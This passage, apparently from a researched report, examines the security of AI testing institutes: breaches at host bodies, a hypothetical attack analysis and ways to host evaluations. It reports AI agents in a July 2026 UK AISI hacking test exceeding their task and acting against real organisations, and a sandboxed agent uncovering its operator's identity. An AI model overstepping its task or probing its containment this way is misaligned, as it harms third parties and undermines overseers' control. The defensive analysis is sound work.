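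Much of the advice would help against human intruders too. Testers should give an agent only the access it needs and discard each machine after a single test, along with anything left behind on it. They should let the agent connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Blocking unapproved connections would have stopped the Sunburst backdoor in 2020. Testers should also look for ways someone could copy model weights. According to the guidance, they should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security, and it is reasonable to expect the same of foreign intelligence services.

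CAISI tests AI agents, so the guidance suits its own work, but the document does not show that the centre follows it. The practices also apply mainly to test machines, and isolating those machines would not protect a test report once someone had emailed it to a colleague.

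## AI institutes inside the British government and the European Commission

Like the United States, Britain and the European Union have put their AI institutes inside larger public bodies, whose computers the institutes depend on. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to a government department, and the European AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In March 2026 the Commission suffered a supply-chain compromise, in which hackers stole a key through a tampered security tool and used it to copy data from one of the Commission's cloud accounts.

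### UK AISI's change of department

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 and housed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments. The institute is to move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

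It is unclear whether the move has happened. In October the Cabinet Office and the institute issued a press release with two other bodies, neither of them DSIT. But on November 30 the web page carrying an open letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), still described the institute as part of DSIT. The website may be out of date.

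Changing departments can create security problems. Staff may need new email accounts and logins, and copies of their old files can stay on the previous department's systems. The same reorganisation creates a OneGov Delivery Agency to run services such as recruitment and security vetting. If the institute uses the agency for these services, another body will hold its staff's identities and vetting records.

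### What developers let UK AISI test

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, because it has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

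When developers cooperate, the institute gets more access than a customer would. In one 2026 test that OpenAI described, the institute's staff switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the model's underlying ability. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and work on the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models. Notes on how to get past those monitors could be very useful to a hacker, even one without a copy of any model.

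Voluntary access at least gives the institute a strong reason to protect this material, since a developer could stop sharing after a leak.

### The research platform and the office computers

UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, which helps explain how it can run its own research platform for testing models. It has been fairly open about the platform's weaknesses. In April 2026, its engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the platform that was meant to isolate it. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A human intruder in the same sandbox could presumably have learned as much.

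In July the engineers used advanced AI models to search the platform for misconfigurations, or mistakes in its setup. They described this as a case study in cloud security, so at least part of the platform probably runs on a commercial cloud service.

The institute also gives away some of its testing software, including Inspect, its tool for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that independent testers in the United States and several other national institutes use it. Outsiders can look for flaws in the public code, but users still have to trust UK AISI as a software supplier, because a tampered release of Inspect could reach several institutes at once.

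Much less is public about the computers its staff use for email and documents. There seems to be no public description of who supplies them, or whether staff keep test reports on the research platform or the department's shared drives. It is also unclear whether staff can log in to the platform with their departmental accounts. If they can, someone who could forge the department's login tokens might get into both the platform and the shared drives.

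The security of ordinary British government systems therefore matters to the institute too. The Cabinet Office reported in October that two trials of advanced AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government. It did not break the figure down by department, and many of the flaws may have been minor. Even so, the government's systems appear to have had many weaknesses.

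### The security changes of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. This was a containment failure rather than an outside intrusion.

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and strengthened its security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which the institute published on October 1, 2026, reported that it had made the three changes it had promised.

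The first was tighter control of internet access. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to match the tools a human attacker would have. Under its new principle, staff must justify such access instead of granting it by default, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

Staff also now monitor tests while they are running. In July they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, but their monitoring was not designed for tests in progress. Finally, the institute reassessed the tests and their environments on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

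The engineers had searched the platform for misconfigurations weeks before the incident. That kind of search would probably not have prevented it, because the agents were using access that the institute had chosen to give them.

The institute called this work a first phase and said it could resume most of its testing, so some tests were presumably still on hold in October. It had not finished improving its security or how it makes decisions about risk during tests.

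The new internet controls should also help against human intruders, since a backdoor like Sunburst has to contact its operators. But all three changes concern the tests, so they would do little to protect a confidential report in a staff member's mailbox.

### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which is roughly equivalent to a government department. Its staff work for the Commission and presumably use the Commission's ordinary email, logins and networks, though there seems to be no detailed public description of their computers.

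The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. The Office can demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. A developer worried about the Commission's security can't simply refuse to share, as it could in Britain or the United States, so the security of the Commission's shared systems is especially important.

### How a security scanner led to the Commission's cloud

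The March 2026 breach began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that checks software for security problems (Help Net Security, *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach*, 2026). A hacking group called TeamPCP had tampered with it, and the Commission received a tampered version through its normal software updates, much as US agencies had received Sunburst.

TeamPCP had designed its code to run inside build systems and send out any secrets it found there. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the hackers obtained an API key for one of the Commission's AWS cloud accounts on March 19. The key also gave them management rights over other Commission accounts.

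The hackers immediately used the key to look for more secrets. They then created a second key for an existing user, which is harder to notice than creating a new user. They explored the account and copied data from it.

The Commission's security centre received alerts on March 24 about possible misuse of the account and an unusual amount of network traffic. The next day the Commission cancelled the keys and told CERT-EU. The hackers went undetected for about five days, far less time than at SolarWinds but long enough to take a lot of data.

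CERT-EU has high confidence that Trivy was the way in, for three reasons:

- The hackers got the key on the same day as the Trivy compromise.
- They went after AWS keys and cloud systems, which TeamPCP's code was built to find.
- The Commission was running a tampered version at the time.

CERT-EU's confidence seems justified. This evidence is circumstantial, but it would be quite a coincidence if someone had stolen the key by another route on the same day.

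Security tools are attractive targets for tampering because they often need to read the code and settings where developers leave keys. Build systems often fetch a tool by its version label, but whoever controls the tool can later move that label to different code. CERT-EU recommends identifying the exact code by its digital fingerprint instead, so that a tampered replacement won't run. But a tool fixed in this way gets no security updates until someone chooses a new version, and CERT-EU also tells organisations to keep their tools up to date. Organisations can do both only if someone checks each new version before approving it, and a well-hidden backdoor could still pass that check.

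Limiting what each key can do avoids this trade-off. If the stolen key had carried only the permissions needed for a narrow job, the hackers might not have been able to copy whole databases.

### What the hackers took

The stolen data came to 91.7 gigabytes compressed, or 340 uncompressed. It related to websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients, 42 of them internal and at least 29 of them other EU bodies. On March 28 ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to leak stolen data, published it all online.

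ShinyHunters claimed to have taken confidential documents and contracts, but CERT-EU had so far confirmed mainly names, usernames and email addresses. The data also included about 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notifications with little content, but some were replies to messages from the public and may have contained the original message. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases, so the confirmed losses could grow.

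No public evidence shows that the hackers took AI Office material. CERT-EU did not name the 42 internal clients, so the AI Office or its directorate-general could have been among them. But a developer's confidential documents are unlikely to have been kept on a system for running public websites. If the hackers did take AI Office material, it was more likely a message that someone had sent through a web form.

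A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the attack had not affected internal systems (Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026)). CERT-EU found no sign that the hackers had moved into other AWS accounts, although their key might have let them. The Commission's staff probably helped limit the attack by cutting off the hackers within a day of the first alerts.

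### The attack on the Commission in autumn 2026

A later attack, which the Commission detected in October 2026, came closer to the systems that AI Office staff are likely to use. Hackers reportedly targeted systems that handle staff payslips, working hours and medical reimbursements, according to Outlook India's *AI Used In Cyberattack On European Commission, EU Confirms* (2026). Such records could help a foreign intelligence service learn who works for the Commission and who might be open to pressure.

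The Commission took some services offline. On November 20 it had no evidence of a data breach (Arghire (2026), *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*). Within days, investigators found that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, a Commission website, and the Commission suspended access to the site (Kovacs (2026), *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*). Early reassurances were too optimistic, as they had been at the US Justice Department and Treasury.

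Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a Chinese-backed group and that the attack was still going on after a month. There seems to be no public explanation of how the hackers got in, so it would be wrong to count this as a supply-chain compromise. The attack does show that hackers can threaten the Commission's staff systems as well as its websites.

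### How much each body discloses

UK AISI is much more open than the AI Office about the computers it uses for testing. It has published an experiment in which an AI agent uncovered information about the institute's work, and has also disclosed a containment failure and the changes it made afterwards. It has said far less about where the test platform ends and the department's office systems begin.

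The Commission has been more open about breaches of its shared systems than about the AI Office's place in them. It announced the March breach three days after the first alerts, and by April 3 CERT-EU had publicly named the compromised tool. EU law requires EU institutions to report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours of learning of them. US agencies have seven days to tell Congress about a major incident, though the comparison is loose because CERT-EU is a technical service, not a legislature.

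The Commission could not have kept the March breach secret for long, since ShinyHunters published the data the day after the announcement. It was less forthcoming in the autumn, when its employees complained about how little it had told them (Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026)).

Neither body has published enough for outsiders to judge how well its AI work is protected from an intruder in the host's network. Both have good reason to keep network diagrams secret, but an independent auditor could confirm that an ordinary office login doesn't give access to the systems holding developers' material. Publishing that conclusion would help hackers very little.

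## How the same intrusions could reach an AI institute

There is no public evidence that anyone has hacked an AI institute through its department's suppliers. But the methods used against Treasury, Commerce and Energy would also work on any office with similar computers. An example can show what such a hack might expose.

### A hypothetical institute

The institute in this example is invented. It belongs to a large department and uses the department's email, login service and remote-support tool. It holds four kinds of material that a foreign intelligence service might want:

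- credentials (accounts and API keys) for developers' unreleased models
- results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including requests that got past a model's safeguards
- confidential documents from developers
- possibly the weights of a model or two

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. A developer can cancel a stolen credential quickly, and it can often fix a weakness once it knows someone has a jailbreak that exploits it. But nobody can take back a stolen document or a copy of model weights.

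Suppose the staff discuss tests by email, write reports on their own computers and keep shared files on the department's document server. Their testing software stores the credentials it needs to send questions to the models. Any weights are on a separate server, but staff open it with their ordinary department logins.

The table shows what an intruder could probably reach by each route. A stolen supplier key has two rows because the result depends on which service the key opens.

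| Route | Credentials | Test results | Developers' documents | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered update to the department's monitoring tool | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Stolen key to the email service | Only if emailed | Only if emailed | Only if emailed | No |
| Stolen key to the remote-support service | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Flaw in the department's document server | Only if saved there | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |

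#### A tampered update

In 2020 the SVR's hackers moved from Orion to agencies' login servers and then forged login tokens. In this example, a forged token would open a tester's mailbox and shared files, as well as the weights server, which accepts the same logins. The monitoring tool may also store administrator passwords for the testers' computers, which hold the credentials.

The institute could prevent much of this by putting its test systems on a separate network, with their own login service and administrators, and by keeping the department's monitoring tool off them. An attacker with a forged department token could still open email and shared files, but not the credentials or the weights.

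A separate network would not protect the institute from its own suppliers. Testing software is an attractive target because it may hold credentials for several developers' models. If hackers tampered with it, their code would run inside the separate network and could send the hackers those credentials, as the tampered version of Trivy apparently did with the European Commission's cloud key. To prevent this, the institute would have to block the software from contacting anything except the models under test.

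The testing tools that the SVR stole from FireEye were similar to an institute's test results. FireEye could publish countermeasures itself, but an institute that lost a collection of working jailbreaks would need each developer to fix its own model.

#### A stolen supplier key

An intruder with a key like Storm-0558's could read the testers' email and nothing else. Weights would be safe because they are far too large to email. The intruder could see only the parts of the other three holdings that staff had emailed, so the simplest protection is to keep those holdings out of email.

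An intruder with a key to the remote-support service could do more harm, because they could take files from a tester's hard drive and use whatever the tester had open, possibly including a connection to the weights server. To prevent this, the institute could give testers separate computers without the department's remote-support tool and have someone fix those computers in person.

An intruder copying data at 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours to steal one terabyte of model weights, but less than a fifth of a second to steal a two-megabyte test report. Staff who watch outgoing traffic therefore have a reasonable chance of catching someone who is copying weights, but almost no chance of noticing the loss of a report.

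#### A flaw in a product the department runs

If the document server had a flaw like the ones in SharePoint in 2025, an intruder could copy the draft reports and developers' documents stored on it. The intruder would get credentials only if someone had saved them in a file, as people sometimes do. Taking the server off the internet, or putting a separate login service in front of it, would keep outsiders from sending the request that exploits the flaw.

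### Access through the developer's own interface

The example may overstate what the institute could lose. Institutes may reach unreleased models only through an interface on the developer's machines, as CAISSI most likely does for most of its tests. The institute would then have no weights to steal, which removes the worst loss in the example.

The institute would still have the documents, the results and the credentials. A tester's credentials can be more valuable than an ordinary customer's, because developers give testers some versions with weaker safeguards. A hacker could ask such a model for help that the public version would refuse to give.

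The developer can limit this risk by accepting the credentials only from the institute's internet addresses, although that would not stop a hacker working through a tester's computer. It can also check its record of questions against the institute's list of tests for any extra questions, which would be suspicious.

Cancelling a stolen credential helps only once someone has noticed the theft. BeyondTrust cancelled its stolen key three days after it first saw something odd, but the attackers had probably started hacking Treasury months earlier.

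### Sensitive work on separate or classified systems

An institute may also do its most sensitive work away from the department's ordinary network. Separate networks have a fairly good record. None of the known intrusions at Treasury reached its classified systems. Carter (2026) reports in *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* that in November 2026 hackers breached a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to collect information from public sources, but no classified material leaked.

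But a separate network protects only what stays on it. Testers still have to arrange meetings with developers, ask about a model's odd behaviour and brief their managers, and they will probably do some of this by ordinary email. CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified anyway.

Classified networks also run some widely used software. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had linked a November 2026 outage of a classified NSA communications network to work on patching PHP, a popular program for running websites. Staff must therefore bring outside updates into these networks, and an update could contain a backdoor. But a backdoor like Sunburst would have trouble contacting its operators from a network with no internet connection.

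#### Senator Warner's remark

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, who had chaired the 2021 hearing on SolarWinds, claimed at another Senate hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The tool was Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner attributed the information to the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

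The Senate Banking Committee's official page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), does not help settle the matter. It has no transcript, and the four witnesses came from a technology trade group, two think tanks and the research group AI Now, not the NSA, so they were in no position to confirm what Rudd had told Warner.

Warner's account is second-hand, and the other comes from an anonymous official. Both describe a model that quickly found weaknesses in very sensitive systems, which is probably true, but it is much less certain that the model broke in. It is also unclear where the model started. If the testers gave it access to a classified network, its success would not show that a hacker could reach that network from the internet.

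The remark is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could steal an institute's files from a classified network, but better evidence that an insider, such as a dishonest employee, could get far into the network with an AI model's help. Classified AI testing also brings models with strong hacking abilities onto these networks, so the testers have to contain the models as well as keep intruders out.

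### Developers' own suppliers

AI developers use many of the same large suppliers as governments. Hackers who breached one of these suppliers might get a developer's documents without breaching an institute, so it is reasonable to ask how much risk the institute adds.

How much a second copy of a document at the institute adds to the risk of a leak depends on how much the institute and the developer have in common. Suppose the document has a 4 percent chance of leaking from the developer in a given year, and the same chance of leaking from the institute. If every leak came from a shared supplier and exposed both copies at once, the total risk would still be 4 percent. If the leaks were independent, it would be almost 8 percent. The real figure is probably in between, unless the institute's department is much easier to break into than the developer.

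But an institute also collects material from several developers in one place, so a spy who wanted documents from five AI developers could break into one institute instead of five companies. Four financial trade groups made a similar point about US bank regulators in a letter to the Treasury secretary, *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, 2025). They argued that federal systems attract hackers because those systems hold sensitive information about many firms at once.

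Some of an institute's material may not exist anywhere else, so a hacker could not get it by breaking into a developer. This could include comparisons of rival companies' unreleased models, or jailbreaks that the institute has found but not yet reported.

### Known breaches and the missing rate

The cases in this history cannot show how likely an AI institute is to be breached, because they leave out failed attempts and any intrusions that nobody has found.

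Commerce had two known email breaches in the seven years from 2020 to 2026, or one every three and a half years, but this is not a reliable rate. This history includes Commerce because hackers got in, so its record probably overstates the risk to a typical department. Undiscovered breaches would make the true rate higher, by an unknown amount. There is also no public evidence that either known breach reached NIST.

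An average would not be very useful anyway, because intelligence services choose their targets, as the SVR did with Sunburst. The risk to an AI institute depends largely on whether a foreign government wants what it holds, and at least one very likely does, given how prominent AI is now.

An institute can still make some decisions without knowing the yearly risk of an intrusion. Keeping developers' documents out of email costs very little, so it is worth doing even if that risk is only 1 percent. It is harder to say whether an institute should pay for its own secure building.

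### The 2025 breach at a bank regulator

The aftermath of a breach is easier to study, because hackers have already stolen companies' confidential material from a US regulator. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises more than 1,000 banks, learned that someone had been reading its email.

The hackers had used a service account (one meant for a program rather than a person) with administrator rights over the OCC's email in Microsoft's cloud. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) wrote that Microsoft warned the agency on February 11 about unusual activity by the account involving staff mailboxes. The OCC disabled the account the next day. Investigators found no sign of lateral movement, which the hackers did not need because the account could already open the mailboxes.

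The hackers took over one of the OCC's own accounts, and the agency has not explained how. No public evidence shows that they used the routes in the worked example, which were tampering with an update, stealing a supplier's key or exploiting a flaw in a product. A supplier may still have been involved, because a contractor managed the email system and the OCC tightened its oversight of that work afterwards. When the OCC (2025) announced that it had notified Congress, its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal warnings that staff had missed.

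The trade groups' letter estimates that the hackers had access to about 148,000 emails, starting in roughly May 2023. They went undetected for about 21 months, nearly as long as the SVR did at SolarWinds. An alert like State's "Big Yellow Taxi" might have caught them much sooner.

The stolen emails included sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Banks also regularly send the OCC reports on their cyber defences and the weaknesses in them, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025 the OCC had not yet told banks whether the hackers had taken any of these reports.

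#### How the banks responded

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, people familiar with the matter told Robertson and colleagues. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, cited media reports that Bank of America had done the same. The OCC said its examiners working inside banks could still see what they needed, and none of the reports suggests that banks shut the regulator out completely.

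David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' decision "historic" and saw it as a breakdown of the regulator's power to examine banks. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, was more sympathetic, telling Sagalow that banks also have legal duties to protect other people's confidential information.

The OCC's slow disclosure made things worse. Its first public notice, on February 26, reported no indication of any impact on the financial sector. The agency declared a major incident almost six weeks later, and some banks learned how serious the breach was from news reports. The trade groups complained that the regulators give banks only 36 hours to report their own incidents. They also said that some examiners kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

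In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, changed how they handle banks' most sensitive material. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets banks mark material as highly sensitive, including network diagrams and detailed security test results. Examiners will consider reading it at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they decide they need one.

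The regulators also promised to warn banks affected by a serious breach within 72 hours of working out which banks those are. The OCC was still working that out two months after it discovered its breach, so it might not have been late under the new rule.

### What the banks' reaction suggests for AI testing

The law requires banks to submit to examination, and some of the largest still cut back what they sent. American AI developers share models and documents with CAISI and UK AISI voluntarily, so they could cut back more easily, and the change might be harder to notice. A developer that had lost confidence in an institute's security could keep its agreement but stop sending internal documents or model versions with weaker safeguards. The institute would keep publishing evaluations, but they would be less thorough.

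An institute can certainly lose voluntary access to models quickly, as UK AISI did in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the two companies would not give the institute their latest models. The institute's security does not seem to have been the reason for the 17-day gap, so the episode doesn't show how developers would respond to a breach.

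There are also reasons to expect a milder reaction. The banks mostly changed how they shared information and did not break off relations with the OCC. Citigroup, which was under stricter OCC supervision than its rivals, kept sharing as before. One bank is thin evidence, but a company that depends heavily on the government's goodwill may be reluctant to refuse its requests. AI developers have some reason to worry about losing that goodwill. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to comply.

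Companies can also use a breach to get something they already wanted. In the same letter that complained about the OCC's security, the trade groups asked for fewer examinations and narrower requests for data. Their security argument was still good, but a developer could just as easily cite security to avoid an inconvenient test. An institute with a good independent audit would be better able to answer that objection.

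Developers could ask for testing agreements that set a deadline for the institute to report breaches. Ideally the deadline would be counted from when the institute first suspects a breach, because a developer can cancel credentials and check its records long before anyone has read through all the stolen email.

### Four ways to host the testing

Institutes could keep sensitive material out of a department's ordinary systems in several ways, and each has a cost.

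| Arrangement | Who argues for it | Cost to independence | Cost to speed | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network | UK AISI runs its own test platform; a privacy lawyer made a similar case about the OCC | Very little | Moving files takes longer, and the network needs its own staff | Very little |
| Testing on the developer's premises | SIFMA and other trade groups, for bank examinations | High, because the developer controls the machines | Testers need the developer's time and space | Moderate, because the evidence stays with the developer |
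| Evaluation without moving data | OpenMined, which is studying it with NIST | Moderate, because the developer runs the test | Each new program needs approval | Low for methods, higher for data |
| Classified hosting | The White House, for tests of hacking ability | Depends on who checks the results | Staff need clearances and secure rooms | High |

#### A separate network

A separate network is the most direct fix for the weakness in the worked example, because a breach of the department's logins would no longer expose the test systems. After the OCC breach, Lisa Sotto, a privacy lawyer, told Sagalow that the regulator should have moved some information to a more secure archive, but admitted that this is very hard when people do so much work by email. An institute would have the same problem, and staff who find the separate network slow will be tempted to email files instead.

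A small institute would also struggle with the expense. Five engineers at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, an eighth of CAISSI's budget, before any spending on equipment. UK AISI could more easily afford its own platform because its budget is much larger.

#### Testing on the developer's premises

SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) argues for reviewing material at the company. Once a company sends a file to a regulator, the company can no longer see who opens or copies it. SIFMA prefers that regulators read files at the company, through screen-sharing, or in an application that records each view and restricts copying. For some topics, it recommends a spoken briefing without documents.

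This would work well for a developer's internal documents. A hacker who controlled a tester's computer could still watch the screen, but would see only the pages the tester opened, whereas the hackers who breached Treasury could take whatever officials had saved.

Testing models on the developer's machines is a worse way to test them. The developer would have the testers' private questions and could train its next model on them. Its staff could also see which weaknesses the testers were looking for. A dissatisfied bank examiner can insist on a copy, but CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over developers.

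SIFMA goes too far in places. It wants banks to keep the results of attacks on their own defences entirely to themselves, although those results are some of the best evidence of whether a bank is secure. Its members are the companies that regulators examine, so they have an obvious interest in showing less.

#### Evaluation without moving data

Under the approach OpenMined and NIST are studying, the tester gets only a result and has to trust that the developer ran the tester's program on the right model and did not alter the answer. The developer also has to read each program before running it, which is manageable for a fixed set of questions but slow for a tester who changes the attack after every reply.

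#### Classified hosting

Classified hosting probably gives the best protection against foreign hackers, and it is the most natural place for model weights if the government has to hold them. Its main drawback is secrecy, because outside researchers cannot find mistakes in tests they have not seen. The White House has kept most of its framework for testing models' hacking abilities secret. In August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not even disclosed when companies would start using the framework.

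The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the classified tests. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that the extra checking would take time and resources but thinks the burden is manageable.

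Using these centres would make the tests more independent without making them public. It would also give sensitive results to another organisation, with its own email, help desk and software suppliers.

#### Combining them

An institute can use different arrangements for different materials. It could read developers' documents on the developers' systems, use credentials that expire after each test, and leave the weights with the developer unless a classified test requires a copy. Test results are harder to deal with because the institute produces them and needs them for its work, so they are the best reason to pay for a separate network.
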